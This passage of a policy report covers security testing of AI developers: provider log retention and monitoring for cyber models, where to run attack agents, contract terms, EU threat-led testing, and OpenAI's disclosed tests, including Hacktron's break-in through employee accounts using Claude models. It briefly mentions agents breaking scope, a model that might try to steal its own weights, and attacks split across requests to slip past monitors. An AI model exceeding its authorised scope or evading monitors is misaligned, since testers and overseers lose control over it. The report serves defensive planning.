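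| OpenAI's outside reviewers | Reviewers, who see samples of flagged content | While the review lasts |
| Anthropic's logs for Mythos-class models | A few approved reviewers, usually after a monitor flags something | 30 days, or longer if flagged |
| Outside tools connected to the agent | The company that runs the tool | Whatever that company's policy allows |

The entry on outside reviewers comes from OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*. (A subprocessor is a company that handles data on behalf of a supplier.)

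Anthropic describes flagged content as a rare exception to its 30-day limit. It is probably rare for most customers but not for red teams, which routinely ask for exactly what the monitors look for. A client should therefore assume that people at the provider may read parts of the test and that some of it may stay in the logs for more than 30 days. Anthropic records every time a reviewer opens a customer's data, and eligible customers can get those records, so the client could ask the testing firm for a copy.

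The monitors can also interrupt a test. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and it accepts that this will sometimes affect legitimate work. The suspension can last seven days, a third of a three-week test, unless someone appeals successfully. If the testing firm hasn't given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, including staff working for other clients.

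### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't keep requests or answers after processing them. A testing firm that OpenAI has already vetted and approved for its Daybreak programme still needs separate approval for ZDR.

A likely reason is that monitoring matters more once a model refuses less. Some attacks show up only across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted attack. A provider that deletes each request immediately can't connect them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential for catching such attacks.

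ZDR also has limits. At OpenAI it doesn't apply to uploaded files, batch jobs or the company's own service for running agents, so a harness that uploads the client's source code as a file leaves a copy with OpenAI even in a ZDR project. Temporary caches can last up to 24 hours. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can promise that an outside website or tool will delete what the agent sends it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether ZDR also covers metadata and safety signals.

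Metadata could reveal a test that an AI developer wants to keep secret. If the testers run their agent inside the developer's network and add that network's address to GPT-6 Cyber's allowlist, OpenAI can work out who the developer is without reading any requests. Sending the requests through the testing firm's office avoids this.

### Private Safety Processing

A GPT-6 Cyber customer that wants ZDR must also set up Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI designed to detect misuse across many requests without letting its staff read them. The customer keeps the requests and answers in storage it controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together, and if they find a problem, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also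 describes a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys only the customer has.

In a security test, however, "the customer" is the testing firm. PSP moves the client's secrets out of OpenAI's logs and into the firm's cloud account, which may be less well protected. A firm that tested several AI developers this way could accumulate records of their weaknesses that would be a better target than any one developer. The firm should at least store each client's records separately and encrypt them with different keys, and the client could ask to own the storage account, if OpenAI's requirements allow it.

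OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for a particular model and customer by giving written notice. It can then store the content in encrypted form, closed to human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. If it thinks it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can keep flagged content and have people read it. So a firm can't honestly promise a client that the arrangement will stay the same throughout a long contract.

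Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, likewise lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and sends alerts straight to them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then needs staff to review the alerts. Most of a red team's alerts would be about its own work, and someone would still have to find the one that shows a stolen key. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gave autumn 2026 as the planned date for a broad release. Until then, it offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which have more safeguards than the Mythos models. The interim offer didn't mention Mythos, so testers who use Mythos should get Anthropic's answer in writing.

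All these schemes limit what the provider keeps or what its staff can read afterwards, but the provider's machines still have to process the client's data. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI is piloting a stronger protection called Private Inference, which keeps requests encrypted except inside isolated hardware that OpenAI can't see into. Only a small group of customers had it in late November.

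### When the model belongs to a competitor

Most clients care only whether a model provider is careful with their secrets, but an AI developer may also compete with the provider. If Anthropic hired a firm that used GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's machines would process evidence of Anthropic's security weaknesses, and perhaps code containing research insights valuable to OpenAI.

Theft from the AI provider worries me more than deliberate spying by it, because a state that broke into OpenAI's logs could learn how to get into Anthropic. Spying is probably a smaller danger, since a provider caught reading a rival's test would risk being sued and losing the trust of its business customers. The danger is greatest before the client fixes the weaknesses. If the client fixes a flaw within a week, a log kept for 30 days describes a working way in for only the first seven, though stolen source code stays useful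 much longer.

The competitor also has some control over the test, because it can suspend the testers' access, tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw the model. It could have ordinary reasons for any of these, so the client would have trouble telling whether rivalry had played a part. The client might also be embarrassed if its customers learned that it needed a rival's model to find its own weaknesses.

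### Four places to run the model

The client can avoid a competitor by choosing another model or another place to run it. In the table, "independence" means nobody who wants a particular result can influence the test.

| Arrangement | Capability | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor's hosted model | Among the best, with some refusals | A rival processes the evidence, even if it keeps none | The client can't weaken the model, but the rival can restrict it |
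| The client's own model, lent to outside testers | Excellent at a leading developer, possibly poor elsewhere | No other AI company sees anything | Weak, since the client controls the model |
| An open-weight model on isolated machines | Roughly four to seven months behind | No provider sees anything | Strong, since the testers choose and adapt the model |
| A model in a neutral or government facility | Up to the best, if developers supply their models | Depends on what the facility's operators can see | Strong, if the operators have no stake in the result |

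For a leading developer, lending the testers its own model looks like the best starting point. The secrets stay where they already are, and the testers may get a model that nobody outside can buy. But a company that wanted a favorable report could lend them an older version or leave its refusals on. The testers should therefore bring their own harness and first test the model on a practice network where they know how well it should perform. They should also keep their own logs, on the client's premises if necessary.

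Outsiders already do other kinds of assessment inside AI developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers four organisations that examine its models and safeguards, and provides for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Those assessments don't test the company's network, but a developer could adapt the same rules for a red team.

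Using the client's own model has two other drawbacks. If the company's engineers and security staff rely on that model, it may miss the same flaws during the test that it missed while helping to build the system. The model would also be looking for ways to steal its own weights, and a developer worried about its model escaping might not want to give it that job without close supervision.

Running an open-weight model on isolated machines keeps the client's secrets from a competitor and avoids the client's influence. The machines can reach the systems under test but not the internet. They can sit in the client's building, and the client can keep or destroy the disks afterwards. The drawback is that open-weight models are less capable. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's hardened network, while GPT-6.2 Astra, only four months later, always did, so the best open-weight models in December 2026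 may still be unable to do it.

A neutral facility could in principle offer the best model without giving the model's owner the client's data. AISI already runs leading models with their cyber safeguards removed, but for its own research. Anthropic has published a design that uses sealed hardware, whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. The hardware produces a signed proof of which program it is running, so the model's owner could trust it with the weights and the client could trust it with the test data.

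Sealed hardware requires users to trust the chip makers instead of the cloud company, and it doesn't have a particularly strong security record, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. *OpenPcc* (2026) finds design flaws in the versions that Apple and Google built. With a government facility, a developer might hesitate to give any state a list of its own unfixed weaknesses, since some governments also break into foreign companies.

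A client can combine these arrangements within one test. Testers could use a competitor's hosted model to attack internet-facing systems, which would reveal little that the competitor couldn't find by examining those systems itself. They could then switch to the client's own model or an open-weight one once they get near the source code and the weights.

### What the contract should cover

Official guidance on handling test data is older than hosted AI models. Scarfone and colleagues told organisations in 2008 to settle how assessors would store, transmit and destroy what they collected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a supplier that handles personal data to get its client's written authorisation before it brings in another company to handle that data, and to report a breach "without undue delay". The regulation protects the names and messages in a test but not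 a network map. Its rules are still a sensible model for the rest, and the contract can apply them to everything the agent reads:

- Consent: the client approves each model and hosting arrangement, and says which systems or files the agent may not show to a hosted model.
- Subprocessors: the firm lists every company that may receive data, including cloud providers, outside reviewers and the makers of connected tools. It gives notice before adding one.
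- Retention: the firm states which ZDR or PSP settings apply to the exact project it will use, and stops the test if the provider changes them.
- Location: the contract names the countries where storage and processing may happen. OpenAI can store data in Britain, for example, but may process it elsewhere.
- Deletion: the firm gives a date for each copy. With a 30-day log, the last day's data outlasts the test by a month, so a promise to delete everything when the test ends would be false.
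- Breach notice: the firm passes on any warning from a provider within hours. If the provider and the firm each took three days, the client would hear after six.

Some of these terms will be hard to get. Anthropic reports that its business customers find it laborious to let another company hold their data, because they have to notify their own customers and change contracts. A small testing firm has little power to change a provider's standard terms, but it can tell the client about those terms before the test begins.

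### Does secrecy rule out strong AI?

Even if these safeguards are not good enough for a developer's most sensitive systems, the testers there need not work without AI. The concern applies mainly to models that another company hosts, and is no reason to refuse the client's own model, or an open-weight one on machines that never leave the building.

Even for hosted models, the client has to weigh the added exposure against the weaknesses that a poorer test would miss. In the earlier example of 100 developers, the stronger test found a route to the weights at 20 more developers than the weaker one. If sending data to a hosted model led to the theft of test records from two of the 100 (an invented figure), ten developers would learn of a route they would otherwise have missed for each one that lost its records. That is probably a good trade, but the thefts might not be independent, because one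 break-in at a provider that served all 100 could expose every test.

Testers can reduce what a thief would get. Their harness can keep passwords on a local machine, give the model only placeholders, and fill in the real password when the agent logs in. This doesn't cover passwords the agent discovers, so the client should change every credential the test touched. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that masks personal information. Testers could run it on data before sending anything out, though it wouldn't disguise the layout of a network.

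The objection is strongest for a small AI developer whose own model is poor at hacking and who could get a strong one only from a competitor. If the developer won't use a competitor's model, an open-weight model is still much better than none. The test report should then name the model and its release date, because attackers with a newer model may find ways in that the testers' model could not.

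## How are official threat-led testing regimes taking in AI-enabled attacks?

An AI developer normally agrees the terms of a security test with its testers in private. Large banks also undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), in which an authority oversees a red team's attack on live systems. The Bank of England has run such a scheme since 2014, and EU law has required these tests since January 2025. They are probably the best official model for testing an AI developer, so it matters whether they reflect attackers who use AI. In 2026 Europe's financial authorities issued several warnings about such attackers, but none changed the testing rules.

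### How a European test works

The European Central Bank (ECB) first published TIBER-EU, its framework for these tests, in 2018. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which makes the tests compulsory for certain financial companies, normally at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU closely. They cover the most important banks, clearing houses and central securities depositories, as well as payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a company if they think a test isn't justified.

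A small control team inside the company manages the test, and a test manager from the authority follows every stage. One group of specialists gathers intelligence and another carries out the attack. The company's defenders normally learn about the test only when the attack is over. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company chooses which functions to test and sets at least one "flag", or goal for the attackers, in each system behind them | Up to six months, including hiring |
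| Intelligence | An outside provider studies likely attackers and the company's exposure, and writes a report with at least three scenarios | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | The testers turn the scenarios into a detailed plan | About 2 to 3 weeks |
| Live test | The testers attack working systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and replay | Testers and defenders write separate reports, then go through the attack together | Up to 10 weeks |
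| Remediation | The company summarises the test and plans its fixes | Up to 8 weeks after the test manager has assessed both reports |
| Attestation | The authority confirms that the test followed the rules | After it approves the summary and the plan |

The company chooses which of its critical or important functions to test, which for a bank might include card payments. DORA defines such functions by how much harm a disruption would do to the company's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The ECB suggests testing at most ten. At least one scenario has to threaten the availability of a service, one the integrity of data and one the confidentiality of information.

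If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network or information about a system. The test manager has to agree to it, and the control team must make sure it is recorded. A leg-up partly compensates for the fact that real attackers can spend months preparing and use illegal methods. It shouldn't give the testers the flag or switch off a security control.

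In the replay, testers and defenders compare what the testers did with what the defenders noticed. They then discuss or try out alternative attacks, an exercise called purple teaming. A test has no pass mark. The attestation lets authorities in other countries accept the test, but it certifies how the company ran the test, not that the company is secure.

A test with a 12-week attack phase would last about 15 months if every other step took the maximum time allowed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* allows only outside testers for the euro area's largest banks. It also notes that the ECB can change how often a bank must be tested.

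The Bank of England's scheme, CBEST, is older than TIBER-EU and has the same basic design, with separate accredited providers for intelligence and testing. It relies on supervisors asking firms to take part, not on a dedicated law like DORA. Hong Kong's scheme, iCAST, is part of a wider assessment in which each bank first rates its inherent cyber risk. Only banks with a medium or high rating have to undergo simulated attacks. An AI developer could use a similar rule to decide which of its models or sites need the most expensive tests.

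### Do the rules cover AI tools?

The TIBER-EU framework doesn't mention AI, so it neither requires testers to use it nor forbids it. Its binding criteria for choosing testers require an outside team to have a manager with five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, five references, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. A team could meet all these criteria without ever having used an AI agent.

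Three people working for 12 weeks provide 36 person-weeks of labour. That is three times what four testers provide on the three-week job in the earlier example, but about a fifth of what RAND's OC3 criminal group could provide over four months. The official rules therefore reduce the shortage of labour but don't remove it, and AI could reduce it further.

Other parts of the framework give a test manager good grounds to ask for AI. The ECB wants testers to mimic real attackers and to combine the methods of several groups, not just repeat old attacks. The regulation expects test managers to be able to challenge the testers' proposals. If the intelligence report describes a criminal group that uses AI agents and the testers propose to imitate it by hand, the test manager could reasonably object. AI could enter the test at five points:

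| Part of the test | What the rules already allow | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence report | A profile of each attacker's intentions and methods | The models and harnesses each attacker has, with their speed and cost |
| Choice of scenarios | One scenario that doesn't depend on past attacks | An attacker with AI that criminals are likely to get soon |
| Testers' tools | Any lawful tools that fit the approved plan | Agents at least as good as the attacker's |
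| Leg-ups | Access or information when the testers can't advance | A timed attempt by an agent before the control team helps |
| Replay | Discussion of what more time and resources would have achieved | A rerun of the failed steps with agents |

The rule on leg-ups comes closest to implying that testers should use AI. Under the regulation, the control team should give a leg-up only when the testers can't advance on their own and "no other reasonable alternative exists". If an agent could search for another route overnight, a test manager might ask the testers to try that first. If the agent finds one, the test also shows that an attacker with the same agent wouldn't need inside help at that point.

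The replay would be the easiest place to start using AI agents. The ECB already asks testers and defenders to discuss what the testers could have done with more time and resources. Agents provide a good deal of both, so the testers could run them to find out. The regulation also lets testers return to live systems during purple teaming to attempt scenarios they couldn't finish earlier. The defenders know about the test by then, so a rerun would show whether an agent could complete the attack but not whether anyone would have noticed it.

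The live test could show how often AI agents escape alert defenders, which neither AISI's cyber ranges nor the Stanford comparison did. In TLPT, the defenders don't expect an attack, and their report has to list the actions they detected, with the matching log entries. If the testers logged which steps people took and which agents took, the replay would show which kind the defenders caught more often. One test would be weak evidence, but authorities can already send anonymised findings to a TIBER-EU knowledge centre at the ECB. A few dozen comparable tests might produce the first reasonable detection rates for AI agents on real networks.

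Some existing rules would limit how testers use AI. Testers' contracts must require security and confidentiality standards at least as strict as the tested company's own, which may rule out some hosted models. Testers also can't bring in out-of-scope systems without permission, a rule that AI agents have broken in other settings. The regulation does require testers to carry out "scope and date kill switches" as part of cleaning up after a test. If testers built these into an agent's tools from the start, the tools would stop working outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date.

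The attestation doesn't have to record which AI tools the red team used. It gives the dates, the functions in scope, whether the testers were internal and whether they met the required standards. Another authority relying on it wouldn't know whether the red team had used last month's best model or none. Adding a line that names the model and harness would fix this with almost no extra work.

### Why the intelligence is out of date

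The scenarios in a TLPT normally come from evidence about real attackers. This keeps testers from inventing an enemy who can do anything, but evidence about a new method can arrive late. An intelligence provider can report the method only after an attacker has used it, a victim has noticed, and investigators have worked out what happened and told others. The testers then use that report for three months or more.

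Artex, the attack harness that criminals adopted in 2026, shows how long official tests can take to reflect a new tool. Suppose a bank's intelligence provider had finished its report on 1 July. After two weeks of planning and 12 weeks of attack, the live test would have ended on 7 October. Artex's source code appeared in July, and the NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, but the FBI did not issue its alert until 13 November, five weeks after the test would have ended. The bank could have followed every rule and still not tested itself against Artex, and its next compulsory test might not begin until 2029.

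A good provider could have written a scenario with AI agents, even if nobody could have named Artex, because Anthropic had already described criminals and spies using its coding agent in 2025. The ECB also encourages the provider to keep sending the testers new intelligence during the attack, and the testers can change their plan if the control team and the test manager agree.

The delay matters more when attackers' tools improve quickly. About seven and a half months can pass between the end of the intelligence report and the deadline for the remediation plan. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, that length roughly triples in this time. Even at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would grow more than twentyfold over the three years between tests. Neither trend is likely to hold exactly for three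 years, but a bank that relied on a single test for that long would be assuming that progress had nearly stopped.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods that intelligence providers and testers often use to label each step of an attack, is of limited help in describing how attackers use AI. The American non-profit MITRE compiles it from observed attacks. In 2024 MITRE added an entry for obtaining AI tools, listed among the preparations attackers make before an intrusion. Testers and intelligence providers can use it to record that a group has AI, but not what difference the AI makes once the group has broken in.

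ATT&CK classifies what attackers do and why, not how fast they do it or how many attempts they make at once. Stealing a password gets the same label whether a person does it in an afternoon or an agent does it in four minutes. The NCSC found that attackers were using AI mostly to exploit familiar weaknesses quickly and thoroughly, a change the labels would miss. A red team that reproduced every labelled step at human speed could therefore claim to have covered the attacker's methods while leaving out the attacker's main advantage. To avoid this, each attacker's profile in an intelligence report could include the time between steps, the number of parallel attempts and the number of people involved.

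### Scenarios about attackers who don't exist yet

TIBER-EU partly addresses the problem of old evidence with scenario-X, which lets one of the three scenarios use methods that nobody has seen but that the intelligence provider expects in future. If the company doesn't choose a scenario-X at the start, the testers can turn one of the three scenarios into one during the attack, provided the control team and the test manager agree.

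By December 2026, criminals with a harness like Artex would belong among a bank's ordinary scenarios, because the FBI and the NCSC have both described such attackers. The bank could save its scenario-X for something that attackers probably can't do yet, such as taking over a well-configured network with a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra. If open-weight models keep improving at their recent pace, criminals could have such a model by mid-2027, long before the bank's next test.

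One objection is that a scenario-X can make any company fail, because testers could imagine an attacker who knows every flaw. The company would then spend money on a threat that may never appear. The ECB wants scenarios to focus on what is realistic rather than on what is theoretically possible. A scenario-X would be more convincing if it had to meet three conditions: a published test has measured the AI's ability, the provider gives a date by which the attacker could plausibly have that ability, and the scenario gives the attacker no other new advantages. The GPT-6.2 Astra scenario would meet all three, although its date is a rough forecast.

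AI also affects which attackers a company should take seriously. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026; data cut-off 1 June) argues that AI substantially lowers the threshold at which an attacker counts as a qualified threat to a financial institution. TIBER-EU builds its scenarios around the attackers with the highest threat scores, so a provider that scores a small criminal group by its past attacks may leave it out, even though the group could now attempt much more ambitious ones.

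### What the authorities did in 2026

On 7 July Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks the ECB supervises. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. In the short term, the plans were to cover faster fixing of software flaws, better monitoring and checks on suppliers. Longer-term measures included replacing old systems and improving recovery after an attack.

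The letter's closest suggestion to red-teaming is that banks hold exercises with "high-speed, high-volume attack scenarios". This appears among the advice on crisis management and recovery, so a bank could follow it by having managers talk through an imaginary attack. Buch doesn't mention TLPT or ask for red teams that use AI. The ECB did adjust its supervision by postponing an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February so that banks could concentrate on the new threat, but it didn't change the tests.

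The ESRB went slightly further on the same day, when it published a formal warning adopted on 25 June. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) names TIBER and TLPT as existing testing frameworks and suggests that authorities consider cooperation arrangements alongside them. It also lists defenders' ability to do AI-assisted security testing among the areas where the new models put pressure on the financial sector. But the ESRB promised only to "consider the need" for the testing frameworks to reflect the new developments.

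The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities then endorsed the warning. According to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*, they encouraged national authorities to include AI-driven cyber risks in their ongoing supervision. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, reports that the three EU authorities consider DORA and the EU's AI Act a solid foundation for managing these risks, which suggests they saw no urgent need for new rules.

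Britain responded at about the same time. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience in May. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* says the Bank of England also published a report on 7 July about the risks AI models pose to financial institutions' cyber defences. Both documents concern the resilience of financial firms in general, not how CBEST testers should work.

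The authorities had some good reasons to deal with defences first. A bank that takes months to install an urgent update has a problem whether or not its red team uses AI, and a better test would only confirm it. Changing binding rules also takes time. The EU adopted DORA in December 2022, but the detailed rules for TLPT didn't appear in the Official Journal until June 2025. A rule naming particular AI tools would have been badly out of date by then.

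The ECB could act much faster through its own guidance, which isn't legally binding. It already publishes separate guides to the intelligence report, the attack plan and purple teaming. By adding a page to each of the first two, it could ask intelligence providers to describe each attacker's AI and testers to explain how they will match it. Test managers could start asking the same questions without any change to the documents.

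### A criminal group, rewritten

A conventional scenario for a bank might involve a criminal group that wants to steal customer records and interrupt payments until the bank pays a ransom. The rewritten version below keeps the group's goal and general level of skill, and changes only its staffing, speed and number of attempts. All the figures are invented except the three-hour figure, which matches the fastest intrusions the FBI has described.

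| | Conventional group | Group with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people with different specialisms | Two experienced people and 20 agents |
| Working hours | Eight hours a day | Day and night |
| Attempts to get in | Three, one after another | 60 at once |
| Time to get a foothold | Four weeks | Two days |
| Time from foothold to privileged access | Ten days | Three hours |
| Response when defenders block a route | The group spends a week on a new plan | Other agents continue at once |

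The new version tests how quickly the bank can respond. If its security staff take six hours to investigate an alert and shut an intruder out, they have plenty of time against the conventional group, but they would be three hours too late against the group with agents, even if they noticed the attack immediately. To stop that attack, they would need someone with the authority to cut off a system in the middle of the night, or software that could do so automatically.

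Many attempts at once can also overload the defenders. Suppose two analysts are on duty at night and each needs 15 minutes to examine an alert, so together they can examine 24 alerts in three hours. If the agents set off 40 alerts at the start of the attack and only one would reveal the break-in, analysts who took them in random order would have a 60 per cent chance of reaching it in time. With 120 alerts, the chance would fall to 20 per cent. Real analysts don't work in random order, and a sudden flood of alerts is itself a warning. The test would show whether the overload or the warning had the stronger effect at this bank.

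The attack would take only a few days of the 12 weeks, so the testers could repeat it. The bank would learn much more from five attempts on different nights than from one, provided the defenders didn't realise they were facing a test. The ECB asks testers to consider the risk of detection when they decide the order of the scenarios. Here that means running the quiet scenarios first, because a noisy attack by 20 agents could put the defenders on alert for weeks. If the defenders did catch the agents, the testers could resume under the regulation's "catch-and-release" arrangement, but only as a last resort.

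A fast scenario also needs faster supervision. TIBER-EU requires a progress meeting at least once a week and recommends daily contact, but a three-hour attack could start and finish overnight while the control team is asleep. Someone with the power to halt the agents would have to be on duty throughout. The control team would also need to prepare leg-ups, such as accounts, in advance, because an agent that waited days for one would no longer be imitating this group.

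The bank should also keep a conventional scenario. If its defenders catch the slow group but not the fast one, they can recognise an intruder but react too slowly. If they catch only the fast one, they probably rely on intruders being noisy, and a patient human could still get through. If the test used only AI agents, the bank couldn't tell which problem it had.

### What an AI developer could borrow

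The ECB allows any company in any sector to use TIBER-EU, and national authorities can extend their schemes beyond banks. DORA covers financial companies, although a test can include the technology suppliers behind a bank's critical functions. A bank's test might therefore include some systems belonging to an AI developer that supplies it. But the testers would be pursuing the bank's payments or customer records, and would have little reason to look for model weights.

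Much of this testing process would transfer easily to AI developers. They would benefit from 12 weeks of attack instead of three, separate specialists for intelligence and testing, defenders who don't expect the test, and a joint replay. The test manager, who works for the authority, might help most. A developer that runs its own test can narrow the scope or help its defenders without anyone outside knowing. In a TIBER-EU test, the test manager can refuse to recognise the result if the company doesn't follow the rules.

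DORA defines critical functions in terms of disruption, so the rules for choosing what to test would need rewriting for AI developers. Someone could copy a developer's model weights without disrupting any service, and the company might not notice for months. The developer would have to list its assets as well as its functions, including any assets that would cause serious harm if copied. The flag for the weights could be a dummy file of the same size, which the testers would have to move out of the network. Another flag, for sabotage, could be making an unauthorised but harmless change to a training run.

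TIBER-EU's limit of one forward-looking scenario would also suit an AI developer poorly. Banks have decades of recorded thefts, but there is no public case of an attacker using an AI agent to steal a leading model's weights, so an intelligence provider that relied on past attacks would have little to report. For a developer, two of the three scenarios might reasonably be forward-looking, as long as they met the conditions suggested above for scenario-X.

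TIBER-EU forbids testers to bribe or threaten employees, but leg-ups (help from the organisation being tested) would let them imitate a corrupt insider. At an AI developer, leg-ups could include an engineer's account and access to unreleased models.

Three years between tests is too long for a company whose models, staff and computing sites may all change within a year. Repeating the whole process annually would be impractical, because a single test can take 15 months. A developer could instead run a full test every two or three years to see how people, buildings and defenders work together. In between, it could run short attacks using the latest AI on the routes to its most valuable assets, to check whether new models have made earlier results obsolete.

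A developer should be especially careful in describing an attestation, because customers or governments might take "independently attested" to mean that the company can keep out a certain class of attacker. Under TIBER-EU it would mean only that the company carried out a demanding test properly. A developer whose testers had reached the model weights on the first day could still receive an attestation if it followed the process and produced an acceptable plan to fix the problem.

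## How far do AI developers test their own security with strong AI?

No authority oversees test attacks on AI developers' networks the way central banks oversee test attacks on banks. Each company decides whether to run such a test, who carries it out, what the testers may attack and how much to disclose. OpenAI has disclosed the most about using strong AI to test its own security, but the best-documented attack on its systems is one it didn't commission.

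Most company statements about "red-teaming" concern a model's answers rather than the company's own security. OpenAI has one bug-bounty programme that pays for security flaws and another that pays for ways to misuse its products, which may not involve a security flaw. Developers also test whether a model can escape its test environment, which is a separate question from whether an outsider can get in.

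### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since at least 2025, when SecurityWeek reported that it was working with SpecterOps on continuous red-teaming of its corporate, cloud and production systems. In a post about getting access to OpenAI's less restricted models, SpecterOps (2026) names OpenAI among the organisations it has worked with, but doesn't say whether its testers use those models against OpenAI.

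OpenAI's own staff do use AI to test the company's security. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. Brockman's *The Defender's Window* describes AI that continuously looks for and probes possible routes through OpenAI's systems, including excessive permissions and badly configured services. AI also assesses almost all security alerts before a person sees them.

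OpenAI then declared an internal emergency and put more than 250 people to work on over 100 service areas with its latest cyber models. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that these staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. They began by collecting existing findings into one list, so some of those issues may have been known already, and the number doesn't measure how much the new models added.

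OpenAI's agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on a running copy of the software, and succeeded with 19.5 per cent. After this step, the false positive rate was 0.81 per cent. In a batch of 1,000 suspected flaws, about 195 would be reproducible, and if the error rate applies to those, only one or two would be false. The other 805 wouldn't all be harmless, because some tests failed for lack of a properly configured copy. OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had approved hadn't yet reached every machine, so an attacker could have exploited flaws that the company's records listed as solved.

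This was a search for flaws by people who had the source code and the defenders' cooperation. It probably made OpenAI harder to attack, but it wasn't a red-team exercise. The published results don't include an attempt to reach the model weights or a measure of how quickly security staff would notice one.

OpenAI announced two further exercises within a week in November 2026. OpenAI says that in the first, researchers from the security company Cathedral work alongside its own teams and use its models to challenge its defences. The second, with the security company Hacktron, concerns OpenAI's connections to other companies' services. OpenAI has also said it uses GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra to harden its own systems.

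| Exercise | Who does the work | What it covers | AI | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps, from 2025 | Outside red team | Corporate, cloud and production systems | No model named | None in the announcement |
| Internal sprint, 2026 | More than 250 OpenAI staff | Over 100 service areas | OpenAI's latest cyber models | Counts of flaws and fixes |
| Cathedral, November 2026 | Outside researchers with OpenAI's teams | OpenAI's defences in general | OpenAI's models | Announced before the work |
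| Hacktron, November 2026 | Outside security company | Connections to outside services | Models in the Daybreak Red tier | Announced before the work |

### How Hacktron got into OpenAI

Hacktron had already broken into OpenAI without an invitation. Three of its researchers, writing under the online names rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, describe the break-in in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). They had spent some months looking for weaknesses at leading AI companies. On 23 July they began examining the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, which another company, Discourse, runs. They used Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 4.8.

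By 25 July the researchers had taken over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Some employees had connected their accounts to the company's code, so the researchers could reach internal repositories. To prove this without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's coding agent to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal codebase. They reported that they went from first discovery to code access in under 72 hours.

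Losing internal code is serious for an AI developer even if the weights stay safe, because the code can contain research insights. The attack didn't reach any weights, and nothing in the post indicates that it could have. But the researchers say the accounts might have given access to other connected services, such as email and Slack, which OpenAI uses for internal chat.

The operation took at most nine person-days if only the three named researchers worked on it, which is less than RAND allows an OC2 attacker. This comparison makes OC2 attackers look more capable than they are, because the researchers were specialists who already knew a good deal about their target. Even so, the case is better evidence about OpenAI's exposure in July 2026 than any certificate, because the researchers got in.

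The episode is poor evidence about how well OpenAI detects intruders, because the researchers warned it first. They reported the problem to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on 25 July and opened the employees' accounts that afternoon. OpenAI had a fix in place by 22:50, roughly 14 hours after the report. It is unknown whether its security staff would have caught an intruder in that time without a warning.

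OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty for the flaw on its own side. It said the bounty didn't cover the attack on Discourse because its rules explicitly excluded the forum from testing. OpenAI couldn't have authorised attacks on Discourse's machines, but a tester who obeyed the rules would have missed the way in.

### The agreement of 6 November

On 6 November OpenAI announced that it would give Hacktron wider access to Daybreak Red, its tier for offensive testing, to test OpenAI's own systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether those systems remain secure when they interact with outside services. Hacktron had exploited this kind of connection in July, so OpenAI seems to have learned from the case.

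The arrangement gives an outside team with a proven record some of the best AI available for attacking a leading developer. It also keeps evidence of the developer's weaknesses from a competitor. In July, Anthropic's models had processed Hacktron's work on OpenAI's weaknesses, but Hacktron can now use OpenAI's own models for that work.

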